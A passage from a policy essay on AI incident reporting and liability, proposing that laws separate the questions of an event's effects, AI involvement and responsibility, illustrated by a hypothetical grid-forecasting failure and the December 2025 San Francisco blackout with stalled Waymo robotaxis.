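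The main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for harms they couldn't control. A manufacturers' association argued similarly in the Tesla appeal, objecting to punishing carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The American Law Institute's Second Restatement of Torts would extend strict liability to harms that nobody could control completely. Under it, a company that blasts with dynamite would be liable even if a stranger's unexpected carelessness or a force of nature triggered the damage, though not every court has followed this rule.

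The forecasting supplier decides how much to test its software, which grids to sell it to and whether to sell it at all, even though it can't control the heat or the contractor. A negligence claim covers only the precautions that a court can identify afterwards, while strict liability gives the supplier a reason to reconsider all of these decisions. Somebody also has to bear the loss, and the families had less control over the blackout than any of the companies.

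The objection is stronger when the person who could most easily have prevented the harm pays nothing. If the supplier bore the whole cost, the contractor would have less reason to inspect the lines. A right to claim contribution solves most of this problem if the contractor has money. The Future of Life Institute's model law leaves ordinary negligence claims in place, so the contractor would remain liable. But it exempts integrators who build products on a frontier model from the strict liability it creates. Suppose an integrator designed the forecasting tool badly and fed the model yesterday's temperatures. The model's developer could face strict liability for the blackout, because a blackout disrupts critical infrastructure, while the families would have to prove that the integrator was negligent. The developer could then reasonably object that it did not control the tool's design.

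Another difficulty is that a liable supplier pays for the outages its system causes but gets no credit for those it prevents. Suppose a system reduces a grid's yearly chance of an outage from 4% to 1%, and each outage costs $50 million. Across 100 grids, the system prevents an average of three outages a year, worth $150 million, and its supplier pays up to $50 million for the one that remains. The supplier can cover this by charging each grid's operator another $500,000 a year, which the operator should accept because the system saves it $1.5 million a year. But operators have a reason to pay the extra charge only if they would otherwise have to pay for outages themselves. If they wouldn't, the supplier may withdraw a system that saves lives.

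These problems are a better argument for limiting strict liability than for rejecting it. The doctrine already has a useful limit. A tiger's owner is strictly liable when the tiger mauls a visitor, but not when someone trips over it while it is sleeping. Similarly, an escaped model that attacks a power grid is a good case for strict liability, since escape and hacking are the dangers that make frontier models unusual. An ordinary forecasting error is a better case for negligence or product liability. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to classify. The model law would make their developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, although developers control only the decision to release. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists less open-source development among the likely drawbacks.

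### Insurance and its exclusions

Strict liability achieves little if the company can't pay. Weil would therefore require frontier developers to carry insurance, starting before a model's public release, since the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. For risks too large to insure, he would let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, scaled to the catastrophe the conduct might have caused.

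Insurers don't yet offer enough cover for this. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That would cover the supplier's $40 million in the grid example, but it is a twentieth of the model law's property damage threshold for a catastrophe. The head of an AI insurance firm told the paper that the billions in cover the largest developers would buy do not exist "on planet Earth". Some people in the industry want the US government to act as a backstop, as Japan's did after Fukushima.

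Correlated failures make the shortage worse. Suppose 30 grids each have a 1% yearly chance of a blackout. If the blackouts are independent, an insurer can expect an average of 0.3 claims a year and will almost never see more than three. If all 30 grids use the same forecasting software and fail together, the average is still 0.3, but once in a hundred years the insurer has to pay 30 claims at once. According to an executive at the insurance broker Aon, as reported in AI Central's *The coverage gap*, insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in one widely used AI model.

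AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary liability policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most US commercial insurers, has issued optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury as well as for harms such as defamation.

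These exclusions also contain linking words, and some are very broad. WR Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the grid operator had such a policy and used an AI forecast on the day of the blackout, its insurer could refuse to pay for any of the harm, including the ten deaths that the heatwave and the failed line would have caused on their own. The Covid-19 insurance case would support the insurer, because the exclusion is express. The word "alleged" makes the exclusion even broader, since the operator might lose its cover if a family's lawyer mentions the forecast in a lawsuit, before anyone has shown that the forecast was wrong. An operator with this policy would have a strong financial reason not to investigate whether AI had contributed.

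## Can one definition serve reporting, attribution and liability?

A grid operator that could lose its insurance by reporting an AI failure has good reason to report as little as possible, and so does a supplier that expects a lawsuit. The problem gets worse when legislators use one definition for reporting, attribution and liability. The European Commission's draft definition of a serious incident includes a but-for test, and the Commission wants reports under that definition both to give authorities an early warning and to make companies accountable. But an early warning is most useful before anyone knows the cause, when it would be unfair to hold a company accountable.

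Legislators could instead ask three questions separately. Did an event with these effects occur? Was an AI system involved? Who is responsible?

### The argument for three questions

The argument has four premises:

1. People can usually see the effects of an event early.
2. A company can check in its logs whether its AI system was involved, without knowing whether the system changed the outcome.
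3. Nobody can fairly decide who is responsible without evidence and a hearing.
4. A duty that depends on all three answers can't start until the slowest one arrives.

If these are true, a duty to report should depend only on effects and involvement.

The premise about effects holds for a blackout but not for every harm. Statisticians often count heat deaths weeks later by comparing the number of deaths with the usual number for the season, and the harm from a chatbot may take months to appear. A legislator can partly avoid this delay by choosing an effect visible at once, such as the number of homes without power.

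Checking the logs works only if the company kept them and knows its system was involved. A victim such as Hugging Face may not know whose model was involved, so the duty to report has to cover developers too.

Responsibility involves both cause and fault, which don't always coincide. A forecast may have contributed to 40 deaths even though its supplier took every reasonable precaution.

A defender of a single definition could reject the last premise, because the law can shorten the wait by accepting a likely cause instead of a proven one, as Article 73 does. But the company then has to judge how likely it is that its own product killed someone, and it has more to lose from the answer than anyone else.

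### Who separates the questions

The combination of all three is new and appears in none of the laws or papers discussed so far, but its parts have precedents. Origin-neutral disaster definitions identify an event by its effects, and the US order on automated vehicles uses involvement as the trigger for reporting. Sidhu and colleagues would separate the description of an incident from its suspected causes, but they also observe that a definition determines the obligations and liabilities of the companies involved. They list the purpose of incident reports among the field's open problems.

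The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates power companies and driverless taxis in the state, already separates some of these questions for wildfires. According to the CPUC's *SED Staff Wildfire Investigations*, a utility reports an electrical incident "potentially associated" with a fire. CPUC staff then investigate whether the utility broke any rules but do not determine what caused the fire. A utility can therefore report a fallen line without deciding whether it started the fire.

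The clearest example of the opposite approach is the Commission's draft, which uses a single causal definition. The advantages are that companies have to learn only one test and a regulator doesn't receive reports about systems that weren't at fault.

### A sample definition

A law that asked the three questions separately might read:

> A serious event is an event, or a series of linked events, that kills or seriously injures at least 10 people, or interrupts an essential service for at least 10,000 people for more than two hours, whatever its causes and whether or not anyone intended it. An AI system was involved in a serious event if it performed a listed task, in the affected area or for the affected service, at any time from 48 hours before the event began until it ended, even if the system did not fail or the event would have happened without it. The regulator lists tasks in which an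 error could quickly injure people or interrupt an essential service. Investigators determine which causes contributed to the event, and a court or regulator decides who is responsible, on the evidence and under the law that applies to the claim. A report of the event's effects or of an AI system's involvement is not an admission of cause or fault.

The numbers are only examples. A regulator could set lower thresholds for particular industries, as the US road-safety regulator does for crashes. The 48-hour period is meant to include a forecast made the day before a blackout.

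### The San Francisco power failure

At 1:04 pm on 20 December 2025, an electrical fault started a fire at a San Francisco substation owned by the utility PG&E. More than 120,000 customers lost power, according to Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an engineering investigation that PG&E commissioned. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis on those streets. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that requests began to rise far above normal at about 5 pm and that answers took longer. Some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

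The three questions could be answered at very different times:

| Question | Evidence | When it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Did a serious event occur? | Power off for more than two hours | About 3 pm the same day |
| Was an AI system involved? | Waymo's records of its cars | The same day to Waymo, 30 January to the public |
| What directly caused the fire? | Exponent's examination of the equipment | 5 May |
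| Who is responsible? | Exponent's work on the root cause, and a hearing | Later |

Even an obvious event can go unreported at first. PG&E did not tell the city's emergency managers about the fire for two hours, according to Local News Matters' coverage of a public hearing.

Involvement was also easy to establish. Waymo counted 829 cars that had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 "stoppage events". The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objected that the count also included stops due to congestion or other drivers, and so did not show how much its cars had affected traffic. It had earlier told the CPUC that only an expert reviewing each stop could determine whether the car had needed help. If each review took 15 minutes, all 1,593 would take about 400 hours. Counting stops without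 examining their causes is much faster, which is its main advantage, but Waymo is right that nobody should treat the count as a measure of blame.

People can also misread such a count. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, although Waymo had only 829 in the area. Many of them must have stopped more than once.

Attribution was much harder. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written for the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. If that car was waiting at a dark traffic light, the power failure and the car's design were both but-for causes of the delay. But the agency admits it is difficult to separate the effects of the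 outage from those of the stranded cars.

Waymo's backlog may not explain every stop. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. The backlog began nearly three hours later, so something else probably stopped that car.

At first, when outsiders could only guess at the cause, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the remote workers' advice, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the fire, Waymo attributed most of the gridlock to the outage but acknowledged that delayed answers had contributed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software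 failure in the cars.

Koopman's distinction would matter under a definition that requires a malfunction, because each car may have worked as designed while the fleet blocked the streets. It doesn't matter under the sample definition, which would have required Waymo to report if the regulator had listed driving on public roads as a task.

Neither of the nearest existing rules would have required this report. The US order on automated vehicles covers only crashes, and according to the European Commission's draft, AI in motor vehicles falls outside Article 73.

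The fire itself had several causes. Exponent concluded that an insulating board had most likely failed because it touched the arms of a circuit breaker, and that moisture and dirt probably contributed. A heater that should have kept the equipment dry was probably off, because it was wired to run only when both breakers in the cabinet were open, and one was closed. Warm rain had followed almost two weeks of cool weather, which made condensation more likely. Photographs that PG&E supplied show the board was already damaged about seven weeks before the fire. A court deciding whether PG&E was careless would want to know all this, but nobody needed to know it to report that hundreds of driverless cars were in the area.

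The sample definition would have excluded an earlier warning. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was active, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. The problem was resolved only after the mayor sent a text message. If that event had been too small to count as serious, Waymo would have had nothing to report, even though the same weakness reappeared in December. A regulator would need a separate rule on near misses to cover such events.

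### An AI system that made no difference

Suppose the forecast in the grid example is correct, but the heatwave and the failed line still black out the region, and 20 people die. The AI system was in use but did not contribute to the deaths.

Under the sample definition, the supplier reports anyway, because it was forecasting demand for the affected grid. Investigators compare the forecast with actual demand, find it accurate and mark it "ruled out". The supplier owes nothing and has spent perhaps an hour on a form, and the regulator has independent confirmation that the forecast was sound.

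Under a causal definition, the supplier wouldn't have to report. That would save the hour, but the only evidence that the AI was irrelevant would be the supplier's own opinion. The regulator couldn't tell suppliers whose forecast was correct from those who wrongly believed theirs was, because neither would report.

The broader rule could lead people to confuse involvement with cause. A newspaper could count the 20 deaths as "deaths in AI incidents", which would be technically true but very misleading. In San Francisco, dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls on the day of the blackout, about 40% more than on an average day, and the large majority did not involve driverless vehicles. A register should therefore list "AI involved" and "AI contributed" in separate columns, and leave the second blank until an investigator has determined whether AI contributed.

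### Duties that apply before any event

One objection is that some duties apply before an event occurs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess whether their models could "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. This requires a causal forecast, because there are no effects to observe or logs to check yet.

Waymo's queue shows what such a forecast might involve. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark traffic light every five minutes, and one time in ten the car asks for help. That makes 16 requests a minute. If the remote workers can answer only eight a minute, cars start to wait. Waiting cars send no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but after an hour about 280 cars are waiting in the street. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores cars that block each other. But a company could do a similar calculation with real numbers before a blackout, and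 hire more workers or change the software.

Before the blackout, Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, so the problem was foreseeable. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to signal to its cars that a region has lost power.

The objection is therefore correct, but it supports a separate definition for prevention rather than a causal definition for reports. The prevention and reporting definitions could share a list of effects, so that a company plans for the kinds of event it would have to report. The city took a similar view in its filing to the CPUC. It wants companies to write emergency plans, test them with local agencies and disclose where and for how long their cars stop, and it considers preparedness "more important than precise attribution".

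Reports can also improve the forecasts. A developer that has never seen a fleet in a blackout has to guess how often a car will request help, but after one full report it can use the observed rate.

### What counts as "involved"

Another objection is that "involved" will eventually cover almost everything as AI spreads.

The sample definition relies mainly on a list of tasks. Driving on public roads and forecasting electricity demand would be on it, but transcribing a doctor's notes probably would not. A task is easier to identify than a cause, because the company knows what it sold the system to do. But the list could have gaps, just as SB 53's list of dangerous conduct omits ordinary forecasting errors. The regulator should therefore be able to add tasks without a new law, and to request a report about a system whose task isn't listed.

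Companies may also dispute whether a system is AI. During the San Francisco blackout, PG&E gave customers wrong estimates of when their power would return. Its chief executive, Sumeet Singh, said at the hearing that the estimates came from algorithms that used limited data. The city supervisor Bilal Mahmood called them "AI-driven", according to Richmond Sunset News (2026). The distinction hardly matters to someone who stayed in a cold flat because PG&E said the power would return within the hour. If the law covered automated systems, not only AI, nobody would have to decide whether the algorithms counted as AI.

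Even a good list can't stop the answer to the involvement question from becoming "yes" every time. Once all grids use AI forecasts, knowing that AI was involved in a blackout won't help investigators choose which blackouts to investigate. The names and versions of the systems will still help them find shared faults, so the question would serve more to identify systems than to filter incidents.

### Reports as evidence

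The hardest objection is that companies will report less if their reports can be used against them. On 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to tell the CPUC even how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company released the total but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

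Several existing rules separate safety information from blame, but they restrict different things:

| Rule | What it restricts | What an injured person may still use |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention | Using a safety investigation to assign blame or liability | Evidence from separate court proceedings |
| US law on the National Transportation Safety Board | Using the Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages | Factual reports by its investigators |
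| California's SB 53 | Public access to incident reports | Evidence that a court orders the developer to disclose |
| EU position on AI incident reports | Treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing | The facts in the report, where national law allows |

Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation. Countries must keep any proceedings to assign blame or liability separate from the investigation. They must also protect certain records, such as cockpit voice recordings and witness statements, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosing them outweighs the harm to future investigations. Pilots and engineers can therefore speak more freely. The airline doesn't get immunity, and victims can still sue.

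The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft and other major transport accidents. Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)) bars anyone from using its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The Board's regulations interpret this ban as covering the reports that contain its analysis and finding of probable cause. Lawyers may use the investigators' factual reports, and investigators may testify about what they observed but may not give their opinion on the cause. A rule like this would let the families in the grid example use the forecast, the demand figures and the times when the lines failed, but not the investigators' conclusion that the forecast contributed to 40 deaths.

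According to AGORA, California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist or victim can't get one through a records request. The authorities can share reports with the legislature and other agencies, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymous, combined information. The exemption itself doesn't prevent a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own records. But a victim must first know enough to sue, and an anonymous summary may not reveal which model was involved.

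The EU's protection is the weakest. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The wording of the reporting duty makes that harder, because a provider that reports under Article 73 has usually decided that its system probably or possibly caused a harm. A lawyer could use that judgement against the provider even if it isn't formally an admission. A provider that reports only involvement concedes just that its system was in use.

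### The cost to victims

Every legal protection for companies weakens the position of the people they may have injured. Suppose investigators have established that the bad forecast contributed to 40 deaths, but the families can't use that finding in court. They have to pay their own expert to rerun the software and simulate the grid. If this costs $500,000, 40 families can split it for $12,500 each. A family suing alone would have to risk the full $500,000 to seek $1 million, and someone with a serious injury worth $200,000 could not reasonably sue.

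Aviation is also a poor model for a rule that protects companies' own reports. The Board has its own investigators and can demand evidence, so its factual reports give victims an independent record. For most AI incidents there is no such body, and the company's report may be the only detailed account. If a law barred that report from court and the company then deleted its logs, the victims would have almost no evidence.

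The patient in the delayed ambulance would face a similar problem. To show that the delay was Waymo's fault, the patient would need to know when the car stopped, when it asked for help and how long it waited for an answer. Even the city doesn't have these details for the day's stops, because Waymo claims they are confidential. At a hearing in March, Waymo also declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it had for each car.

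A fair compromise would prevent a company's early opinions about an incident from being used as proof of fault, but wouldn't protect the facts it reports. Smith wants Waymo to explain what happened and why, including what it doesn't yet know. A company is more likely to do this if a mistaken first guess can't be used against it later. US courts already apply a similar rule to repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent or that its product was defective. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would be used as evidence of fault.

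Victims should be able to obtain logs, recordings and timelines through a court, even if the company attached them to an incident report for a regulator, because these records existed before the report and don't depend on anyone's willingness to speculate. Any protection for the rest of the report should end if the company deliberately leaves out something important, as Cruise did when it failed to report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

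Even with this compromise, companies that fear what their logs show will have a reason not to report, because facts are often more damaging than opinions. For them, the threat of a penalty probably matters more than a promise of protection. Requiring a report whenever an AI system was involved makes that threat more credible, because a regulator can check whether a system was in use far more easily than it can prove that a company suspected its own product.
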